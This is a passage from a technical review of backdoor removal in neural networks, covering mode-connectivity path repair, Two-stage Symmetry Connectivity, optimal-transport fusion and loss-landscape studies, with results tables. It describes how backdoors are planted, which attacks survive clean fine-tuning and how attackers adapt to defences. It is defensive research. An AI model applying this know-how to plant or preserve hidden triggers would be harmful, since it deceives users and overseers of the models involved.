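Peng and colleagues attribute the attacks' survival to the endpoints of the path. They describe path repair as joining the backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself, and they mapped the loss around such a pair for SSBA on CIFAR-10. Both networks lay in the same basin, where the loss was low on clean images and on triggered images paired with the attacker's label.

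In that situation, training hardly moves the bend. The bend starts halfway between the endpoints, at a network that already classifies clean images well, so the gradient is small and the curve stays close to the straight line. Every network on that line still has the backdoor. Leaving the region would remove the backdoor, but minimizing the clean loss does not push the curve out of it.

This account fits SSBA, but a shared basin does not always prevent a repair. Li and colleagues used two identical endpoints, which share a basin by definition, and still reduced the attack success rate to 4.7% for BadNets and 1.6% for SIG. Clean training alone must sometimes move the weights far enough to repair the model.

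Clean training may be more likely to disturb a backdoor when the backdoored network makes many mistakes on clean images, because correcting those mistakes may also affect the backdoor. On VGG19-BN, path repair succeeded against LF, input-aware and WaNet. Those three networks had the lowest clean accuracy before the repair, between 87% and 89%, compared with 91% or 92% for the other five, and they were the only ones whose accuracy rose.

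The difference is sharper for SIG, which survived repair at 5% poisoning but not at 10%. At 5% on PreAct-ResNet18, the network had 93.3% clean accuracy, and the ASR after repair was 95.8%. At 10%, clean accuracy was only 84.5%, and repair raised it to 90.1% while cutting the ASR to 1.3%. The likely reason is that SIG puts its trigger only on images of the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so 10% poisoning leaves the network no clean images of that class to learn from. The defender's data includes clean images of the class, and the network has to change to fit them.

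The SBL attack places the backdoor in an especially flat region of the loss so that it withstands later training. On ImageNet100, path repair raised the clean accuracy of a network with the SBL version of BadNets from 72.5% to 82.8%, but the attack success rate was still 88.6%.

### Which differences could explain the gap

The original tests used separately trained endpoints, a conspicuous trigger, different architectures and a 10% poisoning rate. The amount of clean data is not the main cause of the gap, since the defender also had 2,500 clean images in the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and by Peng and colleagues.

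Peng and colleagues varied the poisoning rate separately. On PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR of BadNets after repair was 2.0% at 10% poisoning, 7.6% at 5% and 18.1% at 1%, so BadNets was easier to remove at higher rates. The poisoning rate made little difference to the hardest attacks. At 10% poisoning, the ASR after repair was still 97.9% for Blended, 94.7% for LF and 88.5% for SSBA. The trigger also matters, because these results come from the same architecture and procedure as the successful repairs of BadNets.

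The choice of t may also have contributed. Zhao and colleagues advise a defender to pick a network whose clean accuracy is about 6 points below the endpoint's. They set this margin after seeing which networks on their own curves had lost the backdoor. In the PreAct-ResNet18 tests in the table, the repaired networks lost less than half a point of clean accuracy. A defender following the advice would have looked for a less accurate network on the curve, although a curve inside a single basin may not contain one.

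Li and colleagues changed only the endpoints, but none of the later studies compared separately trained endpoints with the other designs on the same image classifiers. The closest comparison is between two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, both backdoored with a small patch trigger and repaired with 2,500 clean images. The ASR fell to 1.1% in the original experiment but only to 55.2% in the later one. The networks also differed in depth and poisoning rate, so the endpoints may account for only part of the gap. A direct test would be to train two networks separately on data poisoned with Blended or SSBA, join them, and compare the result with a curve from one of them to its fine-tuned copy.

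Even if separate endpoints turned out to work, a defender with only one downloaded model would have to use a fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint. That design later failed against most of the attacks on PreAct-ResNet18.

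## Permuting and aligning neurons before connecting or fusing models

A defender with only one suspect model can make a second endpoint without training by reordering the model's neurons. The reordered copy gives the same output as the original on every input, including triggered ones, but can be far from it in weight space. Peng and colleagues use such a copy to steer the path out of the backdoored basin.

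### Two neurons in a different order

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

For example, a network might have two hidden neurons with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 3. Listing the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones gives the network's point in weight space, (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping the neurons moves the network to (−1, 1, 3, 2) but doesn't change its function, because the output is still the sum of the same two terms.

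The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5), which outputs zero for every x.

In a larger network, a permutation matrix P_l reorders the neurons of layer l, and the weights W_l become P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ. The factor P_{l−1}ᵀ reorders the layer's incoming weights to match the new order of the previous layer. *Model Merging* (2026) counts d₁! × d₂! × … × d_L! possible orderings for a network with hidden layers of widths d₁ to d_L. A single layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹.

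Reordering neurons can move a solution to a disconnected part of the low-loss region. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for simple networks without activation functions, where a zero-loss path connects some pairs of perfect solutions only after one of them is permuted.

### Matching the neurons of two networks

Two separately trained networks may contain similar neurons in different positions. Neuron alignment reorders one network so that its neurons line up with similar ones in the other. The first step is to run the same inputs through both networks and record how strongly each neuron responds. For each layer, this gives a table of correlations between every neuron of network A and every neuron of network B. The task is then to pair the neurons one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. Assigning workers to jobs is the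 same mathematical problem, and the Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, solves it exactly. Peng and colleagues write it as

P̂_l = argmin_{P_l} Σᵢ ‖x^A_{i,l} − P_l x^B_{i,l}‖²

where x_{i,l} is the list of layer l's responses to input i. The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time and rearranges the next layer's incoming weights after each match.

Aligning neurons can remove the loss barrier between independently trained networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that Git Re-Basin joined two such ResNets on CIFAR-10 by a straight low-loss line. One version of Git Re-Basin matches neurons by their responses, and another matches them by their weights. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such a connection is possible for all solutions that ordinary training finds on a task, if the network is wide enough.

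Averaging networks does not always work well, even after they are aligned. *REPAIR* (2022) found that the neurons of an averaged network respond less to differences between inputs as the layers get deeper, and proposes rescaling their responses to address this. The evidence for alignment also comes mainly from pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that finding a good permutation for each pair does not show that a single ordering of one network suits all the others at once. Such an ordering would be more useful for merging many independent models.

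### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues call their repair Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). It uses alignment in both directions, first to separate two networks and then to bring them back together. All training uses the defender's clean data. For image classifiers, one round has five steps:

1. Copy the network and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible. This is the alignment problem with a maximum in place of the minimum.
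2. Train a Bézier curve from the original to the misaligned copy for 200 epochs, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder this network's neurons to match the original's as well as possible.
4. Train a second curve, from the original to the realigned network, for another 200 epochs, and again take the network at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result for five epochs at a very low learning rate, and start the next round from it.

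The defender runs three rounds. On CIFAR-10, this takes 1,200 epochs of curve training on 2,500 images, equivalent to 60 passes over the full training set, compared with 100 passes to train the original classifier.

The first step changes neither the clean loss nor the triggered loss, because the copy computes the same function. The first curve raises both. Before training, the network at t = 0.4 blends 60% of the original with 40% of a copy whose neurons have unrelated functions, much like the midpoint in the two-neuron example. Training must rebuild a working classifier from this blend, and because it uses only clean images, the network does not relearn the backdoor. Peng and colleagues found that the triggered loss for SSBA rose sharply along this curve. The clean loss also rose, so a network from the middle would be a poor classifier.

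Realignment again leaves the outputs unchanged. Along the second curve, the triggered loss rises gradually from the original network towards the realigned one, and the clean loss can be much lower than on the first curve. At t = 0.4, the weights are a mix of 36% original network, 48% trained bend and 16% realigned network. One round did not remove the SSBA backdoor, but the ASR along the second curve fell with each further round. At a 10% poisoning rate, fewer than three rounds were enough for some attacks, including BadNets, but at 1% the defender needed all three to stop every attack.

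### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about three networks, A, B and C, each with close to the lowest possible loss on a dataset D. It compares a curve from A to B with a curve from A to C, under these assumptions:

- in every layer, B's responses to D are at least as close to A's as C's responses are;
- B and C have the same weight norm in every layer, meaning the same square root of the sum of squared weights;
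- the displacements of the two bends from their midpoints also have equal norms in every layer;
- the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, so a change in their input changes their output by at most a fixed multiple.

The average loss along the two curves then has upper bounds U_AB and U_AC, with U_AB ≤ U_AC. A corollary applies this to three orderings of network B's neurons. The bound is lowest when B is aligned with A and highest when B is maximally misaligned. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) earlier proved that alignment tightens the bound for straight lines.

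In the first stage of TSC, the comparison is between an unpermuted copy of the backdoored network and a permuted one. The first assumption holds on any data because an unpermuted copy responds exactly as the original does. The second holds because reordering weights does not change their norm. The third is less certain because training determines how far each bend moves. This may not matter much in practice, since a larger displacement raises the bound, and the bend probably has to move farther on the curve to the permuted copy.

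More seriously, the theorem compares upper bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves. If the loss is at most 2 on one curve and at most 5 on another, the actual values could still be 1.5 and 0.5. The abstract says the analysis proves that TSC amplifies the loss on poisoned samples, but the theorem establishes only that this loss has a higher upper bound.

The theorem also applies to clean data, where misalignment raises the upper bound too, so it cannot explain why the repair removes the backdoor and keeps most of the clean accuracy. The more likely explanation, as for path repair, is that the training data are clean. The measured losses and ASRs are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

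### Results and the cost in accuracy

TSC brought the ASR below 15% for every attack that Peng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet100. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR for six attacks, with a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned: before | After TSC | ImageNet100, 0.5% poisoned: before | After TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
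| BadNets | 92.6% / 88.7% | 89.2% / 1.9% | 84.3% / 99.8% | 80.2% / 0.2% |
| Blended | 93.7% / 99.6% | 90.1% / 10.5% | 84.4% / 94.3% | 76.6% / 12.6% |
| LF | 93.4% / 98.0% | 88.5% / 3.8% | 84.2% / 98.9% | 78.8% / 5.4% |
| SSBA | 93.3% / 94.9% | 89.4% / 2.2% | 84.3% / 95.3% | 79.6% / 1.5% |
| Input-aware | 91.5% / 90.2% | 90.4% / 5.1% | 76.6% / 69.9% | 80.1% / 4.6% |
| WaNet | 91.8% / 85.5% | 90.5% / 1.3% | 83.3% / 53.9% | 80.7% / 0.3% |

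Path repair had left Blended, LF, SSBA and the input-aware backdoor almost intact on this CIFAR-10 architecture. TSC removed most of each but lowered accuracy. For Blended, clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 76.6% on ImageNet100. TSC also worked on the two other CIFAR-10 architectures, VGG19-BN and Inception-v3, where the highest ASR after repair was 9.1%. On ImageNet100, it reduced the ASR of the SBL version of BadNets, which is built to withstand later training, to 0.3%.

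Other repairs sometimes did better on individual attacks. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours flat regions of the loss, reduced the ASR of SSBA on CIFAR-10 to 2.9% and kept 92.7% clean accuracy, 3.3 points more than TSC. But it left an ASR of 29.6% for Blended on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on ImageNet100. SAU, which searches for input changes that act like triggers and trains the network to ignore them, beat TSC on both ASR and clean accuracy for Blended on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy fell to 65.4% against BadNets at 1% poisoning. TSC's main advantage is that one group of settings worked across many attacks, which matters to a defender who does not know which attack the model contains.

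A defender may also repair a model that never had a backdoor. In that case, TSC lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100. These runs may not be fully comparable with the others, because path repair lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the same clean CIFAR-10 model but by less than half a point on most of the backdoored ones.

Peng and colleagues trained one 200-epoch curve for path repair and six curves for TSC, so some of TSC's improvement could come from extra training. The first TSC curve is a fairer comparison because it is as long as the path-repair curve. ASR and clean accuracy both fell faster towards the middle of that TSC curve, which supports a real effect of misalignment. Repeating path repair for six curves would show how much of the final result depends on misalignment.

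### Repairing CLIP with other images

TSC needs no labels if the original training method used none, so it can repair an image encoder directly. For encoders trained with SimCLR, it lowered the ASR of the BadEncoder attack to at most 10.3%, including on house numbers, where path repair had failed.

The contrast was greater on CLIP, where path repair had barely weakened the backdoor. Peng and colleagues used two rounds with t = 0.25 and trained each curve for two epochs on captioned images from MS-COCO. The ASR fell from at least 97.9% to at most 5.3% on all five tasks when they trained a classifier on CLIP's features, and it fell to at most 2.0% when CLIP matched images directly to text labels.

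The effect on ordinary performance depended on the task. With direct matching to text labels, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 41.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.9% to 17.2% on traffic signs, but rose from 71.2% to 75.1% on Pascal VOC 2007. Peng and colleagues suggest that MS-COCO resembles the VOC photographs much more than it resembles tiny CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs, so CLIP lost features that the repair data did not use. A defender who checked accuracy only on photographs like those in MS-COCO would miss these losses.

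### Choosing t and the number of rounds

Peng and colleagues varied t and the number of rounds on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over twelve attacks. Moving t towards 0.5 removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy. Beyond 0.5, accuracy rose and removal weakened. Additional rounds made removal more reliable across attacks but also lowered accuracy somewhat. For a SimCLR encoder, a single round at t = 0.2 was enough in one test, but they chose two rounds at t = 0.25 to be safer.

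They chose t = 0.4 and three rounds by looking at the ASR on many of the CIFAR-10 attacks used in the main results. But the same settings worked on GTSRB and ImageNet100, so they seem to carry over reasonably well to new datasets.

### An attacker who prepares the symmetric path

An attacker who knows about TSC could try to preserve the backdoor along the first curve. To test this, Peng and colleagues permuted a backdoored network to make a misaligned copy, then trained a curve between the two on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. They adjusted both endpoints as well as the bend, and released one endpoint as the attacked model.

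TSC still reduced the ASR to between 1.6% and 7.3% for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and to at most 9.6% on ImageNet100. A loss map for BadNets showed that the attacker had created a curve with low loss on triggered inputs, but the defender's training led to another curve where that loss was high. The defender trains only on clean data. Many permutations also misalign a network equally badly, so the defender's permuted copy may not be the one the attacker prepared for.

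This is limited evidence that the defence would withstand a determined attacker. The prepared version of Blended ended with an ASR of 7.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary version, so the preparation did not help the attacker there. The attack did not simulate the defender's clean training, the second curve or the repeated rounds. An attacker who optimised the released weights against the full procedure would be a harder test.

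### Fusing a pruned model with the original

Alignment methods can also help a defender who has no clean data. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) remove suspicious neurons from a copy of the backdoored network and then fuse the copy with the original, a method they call Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR).

To find the suspicious neurons, the defender generates images of random noise with random labels and trains the network for 20 steps to increase its loss on them. This is called random unlearning. A neuron's weight change is the sum of the absolute changes in its weights:

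NWC_j = ‖θ_unlearned,j − θ_backdoored,j‖₁

For the attacks shown in Lin and colleagues' plots, neurons that changed a lot when the network unlearned random noise also tended to change a lot when it unlearned poisoned images. The defender can therefore use noise to rank neurons without seeing the trigger. The defender then returns to the original backdoored weights and prunes the 5% of neurons that changed most.

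Pruning alone removes the backdoor but can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Against SSBA on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate to 0.02% but left clean accuracy at only 40.6%. Fine-tuning would normally restore the accuracy, but it requires clean data.

The defender could average the pruned network with the original. The two differ only in the pruned neurons, so if pruning sets those weights to zero, an equal average restores them at half their original values. This restored most of the accuracy but also much of the backdoor, with an ASR of 81.1% for BadNets, 60.4% for LF and 40.6% for SSBA.

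OTBR fills the pruned positions differently, using optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Unlike a permutation, which pairs each neuron with exactly one other, a transport plan can divide a neuron among several positions. In each layer, every neuron of the pruned network supplies an equal amount of mass, and each position in the backdoored network receives an amount proportional to its weight change. The plan T minimises Σᵢⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ under those constraints, where Cᵢⱼ, the cost of moving mass from neuron i to position j, is the squared distance between the two neurons' weights.

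The new weights at a position are the average of the neurons sent there, weighted by how much mass each contributed. A position with a small weight change needs little mass, and its own unpruned neuron can supply it at almost no cost, so it tends to stay the same. Spare mass goes to the suspicious positions, which are filled with a mixture of other neurons. Finally, the defender averages this transported network with the backdoored one:

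θ* = λθ_transported + (1 − λ)θ_backdoored, with λ = 0.5

The pruned network already has its neurons in the original order, so the transport step does more than align them, redistributing ordinary neurons into the positions most likely to carry the backdoor. The tests fit this explanation, since setting the mass uniformly or at random, instead of by weight changes, did not repair networks consistently. With uniform mass, the optimal plan would keep most neurons where they were, which is close to plain averaging.

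### Repair without data compared with TSC

Lin and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 10 points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, while CLP, an earlier method that also needs no data, succeeded in two. The average ASR after repair was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, 3.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points.

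Both groups attacked a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, using code based on *BackdoorBench*. They trained their networks separately, but ASR before repair was at least 88% in every case. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR after repair.

| Attack | TSC, with 5% clean data | OTBR, with no data |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.1% / 1.2% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 90.3% / 8.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
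| Input-aware | 92.1% / 3.1% | 86.5% / 0.4% |
| LF | 90.7% / 3.9% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 90.5% / 3.7% | 85.3% / 9.5% |
| WaNet | 92.0% / 1.0% | 88.1% / 10.9% |

OTBR did better against Blended, the hardest of these attacks for TSC, but TSC kept more accuracy against the last four. OTBR is much faster, taking about three seconds on CIFAR-10.

On BadNets, the method worked with 5% to 25% of neurons pruned and λ between 0.4 and 0.8. It also worked at lower poisoning rates, although at 1% on Tiny ImageNet its clean accuracy fell from 57.2% to 48.3%. For LF on a VGG19-BN, the ASR was still 18.4%, which meets the 20% standard for success but not the 15% standard of Peng and colleagues.

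OTBR depends on the backdoor being concentrated in neurons that change a lot during random unlearning. An attacker who controls training could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons or make other neurons change more. Lin and colleagues tested seven existing attacks, but none was designed to defeat OTBR's ranking of neurons by how much they change.

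## The loss landscape around backdoored and clean solutions

Path repair and TSC both depend on where backdoored and clean networks lie in weight space. Some groups have measured how steeply the loss rises near a backdoored network, and others have measured the loss along a line from a backdoored network to a repaired one. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because some computed the loss on clean images and others on triggered ones.

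### One set of weights, two losses

The clean loss and the triggered loss (the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label) form two separate landscapes over the same weights. A backdoored network is at a low point in both, while a clean network is at a low point only in the clean landscape.

Networks with low clean loss form a region, C. Those that also have low triggered loss form a smaller region, B. A repair has to move the network out of B while keeping it in C.

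Sharpness and connectivity are separate properties of either landscape. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises close to one network, and connectivity is whether the loss stays low along a path to another. A network in a sharp minimum can still be connected to other good networks, just as a valley with steep walls can have a level floor.

### The top Hessian eigenvalue

Researchers usually measure sharpness with the Hessian H, a table of all the second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small step of length ε in a direction v (a vector of length 1) raises the loss by about

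½ ε² vᵀHv

A step of length ε raises the loss most along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, where the rise is ½ε²λ_max. If λ_max is 20, a step of 0.05 in that direction raises the loss by 0.025. If λ_max is 574, the same step raises it by 0.72, which is large for a ten-class network, since random guessing gives a loss of 2.3.

This measurement is very local. The two VGG networks that Garipov and colleagues connected were 50 units apart, a thousand times the length of that step. λ_max also describes only the steepest direction, and a repair can move in others.

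### Evidence that backdoors make minima sharper

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoored network settles in a sharper minimum because it has to learn both clean and poisoned data. They trained PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and measured sharpness by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, computed on clean images. It was 20.1 for a clean network and between 564 and 716 for networks with four different backdoors. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to eight attacks and found values from 514 for SIG to 718 for a clean-label attack.

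They also propose that further training removes a backdoor by moving the network to a flatter minimum. Their 2023 results for BadNets fit this idea. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered λ_max from 573.8 to 4.4 and the ASR from 100% to 4.9%. When they tuned only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent, λ_max was still 556.1 and the ASR 98.3%. Their method also tunes only the last layer, but it adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss. It lowered λ_max to 2.8 and the ASR to 1.9%.

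Training that changes a network more could reduce sharpness and ASR for separate reasons, so this correlation does not show that flattening removes the backdoor. The 2024 repair method allows a better test because it adds a sharpness penalty to fine-tuning. For eight attacks, fine-tuning without the penalty reduced the ASR from about 100% to between 2.7% and 6.4%, and adding the penalty brought it down to between 0.1% and 2.6%. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for most of the drop, although it may itself flatten the loss.

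A flatter minimum also doesn't mean the network has returned to the clean solution. The BadNets network repaired in 2023 was in a much flatter minimum than the clean network (λ_max of 2.8 against 20.1), but its clean accuracy was lower (88.3% against 95.2%).

Karim and colleagues support their claim that backdoored minima are sharper with a theorem about how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights move. If L_c limits this rate for clean images and L_b limits it for poisoned ones, the theorem gives L_b as the limit for the whole training set, with L_c < L_b. Since λ_max cannot exceed the limit, the higher limit allows a backdoored network to have a sharper minimum. It does not prove that the minimum is sharper, because a limit that holds across a whole region does not determine the curvature at the particular minimum that training finds.

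The sharpness figures after repair also need checking. For the four attacks in both papers' sharpness tables, the 2024 method has exactly the same λ_max and ASR as the 2023 method, although the two repairs work differently. The 2024 paper also tests ANP, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to small weight changes. Its λ_max values for ANP have the same decimal digits as the 2023 values for ordinary fine-tuning: 8.42 and 4.42 for BadNets, 8.65 and 4.65 for Blend, 9.41 and 3.41 for Trojan, and 11.34 and 2.34 for the input-aware attack. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree in this way, so these figures are weak evidence until somebody reproduces them.

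### Conflicting measurements in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues used 1,024 CIFAR-10 images to measure sharpness separately on clean and triggered inputs. They used the same architecture and poisoning rate as Karim and colleagues but found that most backdoored networks were at relatively flat points of the clean loss. They singled out WaNet as very sharp, but its λ_max of 176.2 is only about a third of the lowest value that Karim and colleagues found for any backdoored network.

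On triggered images, sharpness depended on the attack. For LF, SIG and TrojanNN, which add the same trigger to every image, the triggered loss was even flatter than the clean loss. For the input-aware attack, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary from image to image, the triggered loss could be very sharp. BadNets was an exception because its triggered loss was very sharp even though its patch is always the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one route through the network, which would make the output highly sensitive to changes in some layers.

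The three flat cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning triggered images creates the sharpness. With 10% poisoning, the Hessian of the training loss is roughly H = 0.9H_clean + 0.1H_triggered, so its λ_max cannot exceed the same weighted average of the clean and triggered λ_max. If the triggered loss is flatter than the clean loss, the training loss therefore cannot be sharper than the clean loss at the same weights. Learning the backdoor could still move the network to weights where the clean loss itself is sharp, but most of the backdoored networks in BackdoorBench were not at such weights.

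The two groups also disagree about how repairs affect sharpness. Karim and colleagues report that ANP reduced λ_max for BadNets from 573.8 to 8.4. Wu and colleagues tested four defences against BadNets and Blended and found that the loss generally became sharper, especially after ANP and after ABL, a defence applied during training. They warn that the triggered Hessian has little meaning after a successful repair, because the network is no longer at a minimum of the triggered loss. The slope is therefore not zero, and the formula for a small step no longer holds.

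Differences in training may account for part of the disagreement, because λ_max depends on the size of the weights as well as on what the network does. If batch normalisation directly follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged, but the second derivatives for those weights fall to a quarter. Two groups that used different learning rates or different penalties on large weights could therefore get different values of λ_max for networks that behave alike. Measuring both groups' networks with the same code would show whether the gap comes from training or measurement.

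Training a backdoored network towards a flatter minimum can weaken the attack. When Karim and colleagues penalised sharpness while training a BadNets network, its ASR fell from 100% to 76% at the strongest penalty. However, *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can train effective backdoors in flat regions, so a flat minimum is no evidence that a network is clean.

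### The line from a backdoored to a repaired network

Pham and colleagues took ResNet-18 classifiers with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic-sign set GTSRB, and fine-tuned each on clean images until the backdoor was nearly gone. They then measured the clean and triggered losses of networks along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. From the original to the fine-tuned network, clean loss and clean accuracy barely changed, while the triggered loss rose gradually and the ASR fell to nearly zero. Fine-tuning had moved the network out of the original's basin in the triggered loss while keeping it in the same basin in the clean loss.

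Min and colleagues drew similar lines from backdoored networks to networks repaired by several methods. Along each line they plotted the backdoor error, 1 − ASR on triggered test images, averaged over the attacks in each setting. A high backdoor error is good for the defender because it means the attack fails more often. On every line, the error was low at the backdoored end and high at the repaired end. Min and colleagues call this rise a barrier and conclude that backdoored and repaired networks lie in different basins. They place all the repaired networks in one basin because lines between networks repaired by different methods had high backdoor error throughout and no barrier.

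"Barrier" and "basin" have unusual meanings here. Under Frankle and colleagues' definition, a line along which backdoor error climbs steadily from 0% to 98% has a barrier of 49 percentage points, even though the error never peaks between the endpoints. The basin that repaired networks share is a plateau where the triggered loss is high. This does not conflict with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned copies of one network share a basin, because they measured error on ordinary data.

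### How a low ASR can hide a nearby backdoor

Min and colleagues compared five practical repairs with "exact purification", in which they fine-tuned the network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The networks at the repaired end of the line looked equally good. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned by BadNets, the attack success rate was 0.9% after exact purification and 0.8% after FST, one of the practical methods.

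The methods differed along the path back towards the backdoored network. For the practical methods, the ASR rose above 20% once t was below 0.5. After exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point, and the backdoor error stayed high until t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight comes from the backdoored network. A low ASR at t = 1 shows that the repaired network is outside region B, but not how far it is from the edge.

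Clean training probably stops near the edge because the clean loss is low on both sides, so it does not push the weights farther. Exact purification also penalises any remaining response to the trigger, which can keep pushing the weights away after the ASR has fallen.

Min and colleagues infer that the practical repairs stop too close to the backdoored network. This would explain why the backdoors came back so quickly when the team tuned the repaired networks on a few poisoned images. The inference is supported by a repair they designed to move farther along the line, which resisted such tuning much better.

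However, t measures a fraction of each line, not a distance. If one repair moves the weights 10 units and another moves them 30, then t = 0.5 is 5 units from the backdoored network in the first case and 15 in the second. The curves show what fraction of its own move each repair can lose before the backdoor returns. Comparing distances would also require the length of each line. Tuning on poisoned images need not follow the straight line back, so there may be a shorter path into B.

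### Networks that rely on different cues

A backdoored and a clean network can classify ordinary images equally well while responding differently to one feature, the trigger. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studies such differences without using backdoors. It calls a network invariant to a change in one attribute of an input, such as its background, if the change does not raise the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. A clean network and a backdoored one are dissimilar by this definition, because adding the trigger affects only the backdoored one.

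Lubana and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to use different cues. For one, they added a 3-by-3 box to the images at a position that depended on the class, so the network could learn the box's position instead of the object. They trained the other without boxes. When they moved the boxes to random positions, the network trained with boxes lost much of its accuracy and the other lost none.

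The straight line between the two networks had a loss barrier, and permuting the neurons to match did not remove it. A quadratic curve, the kind path repair uses, easily joined them at low loss. But the networks along that curve did not all respond in the same way to the altered images. Their reliance on the box changed, even though the loss stayed low on the data used to train the curve.

Lubana and colleagues conclude from their analysis that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as permutation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes this as a conjecture and adds that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that the networks share mechanisms. For example, the clean loss has no barrier along the BadNets line of Pham and colleagues,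 but only one of the two endpoint networks has a working backdoor.

Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may leave a network's reliance on a misleading cue intact, since the fine-tuned network is usually linearly connected to the original. Their warning fits the cases in which backdoors survived fine-tuning. But a defender cannot tell from linear connectivity alone whether a backdoor survived. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths are common between networks that share their early training. Such a path is therefore likely between a network and its fine-tuned copy, with or without the backdoor.

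The box experiment also differs from a backdoor attack in that the box always agreed with the true class during training, so the first network could classify images from the box alone. A backdoored network must still recognise objects whenever the trigger is absent, so it has much more in common with a clean network. The barrier that Lubana and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller, or absent, between a clean and a backdoored network with the same starting point.

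Other work on ordinary networks confirms that networks with low loss can behave differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes experiments from 2022 in which several trained networks formed the corners of a large low-loss region, where any weighted average of their parameters also worked well. All the corner networks had high accuracy, but few correct predictions were common to all of them.

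### What low clean loss leaves open

Low clean loss along a path shows that the path stays in region C, but not whether it stays in B. For SSBA, Peng and colleagues mapped the line between a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy, and it stayed in B throughout. Pham and colleagues' BadNets line left B. In Zhao and colleagues' prepared attack, one of two curves between the same endpoints stayed in B and the other left it.

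The clean loss depends only on a network's outputs for ordinary inputs, so two networks with the same clean loss can produce different outputs for triggered inputs. Training on clean data can still change the outputs for triggered inputs, because the same weights process both kinds of input.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it and test for such a change with the reconstruction. BTI, one of the five practical repairs that Min and colleagues tested, reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the ASR after BTI was at most 2.6% for all four attacks. But on the line from the repaired network back to the backdoored one, the backdoor reappeared much sooner than it did after training with the real trigger. Min and colleagues conclude that the reconstructed triggers miss some of the features the network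 had learned. A path that looks safe when tested with a reconstructed trigger may therefore still contain networks that respond to the real one.

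## Averaging a backdoored model with other fine-tuned models

Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model with others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model for the same kind of task. This removed most of the backdoor, even when the other models all had backdoors of their own.

*Fine-mixing* (2022) had already repaired backdoored BERT models by resetting some weights to their pretrained values and then fine-tuning the mixed weights on a small clean dataset. It reset either a random selection of weights or those that the original fine-tuning had changed most. Resetting more weights removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy, because the pretrained model had not learned the task. The other fine-tuned models in an average can already do the task, so a defender who uses them may be able to skip the fine-tuning on clean data.

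### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

Averaging n models scales each one's task vector by 1/n. Suppose fine-tuning makes the same change s in every model to teach it the task, and the suspect model also contains a backdoor change b. If W_pre is the pretrained weights, the average is

W′ = W_pre + s + b/n

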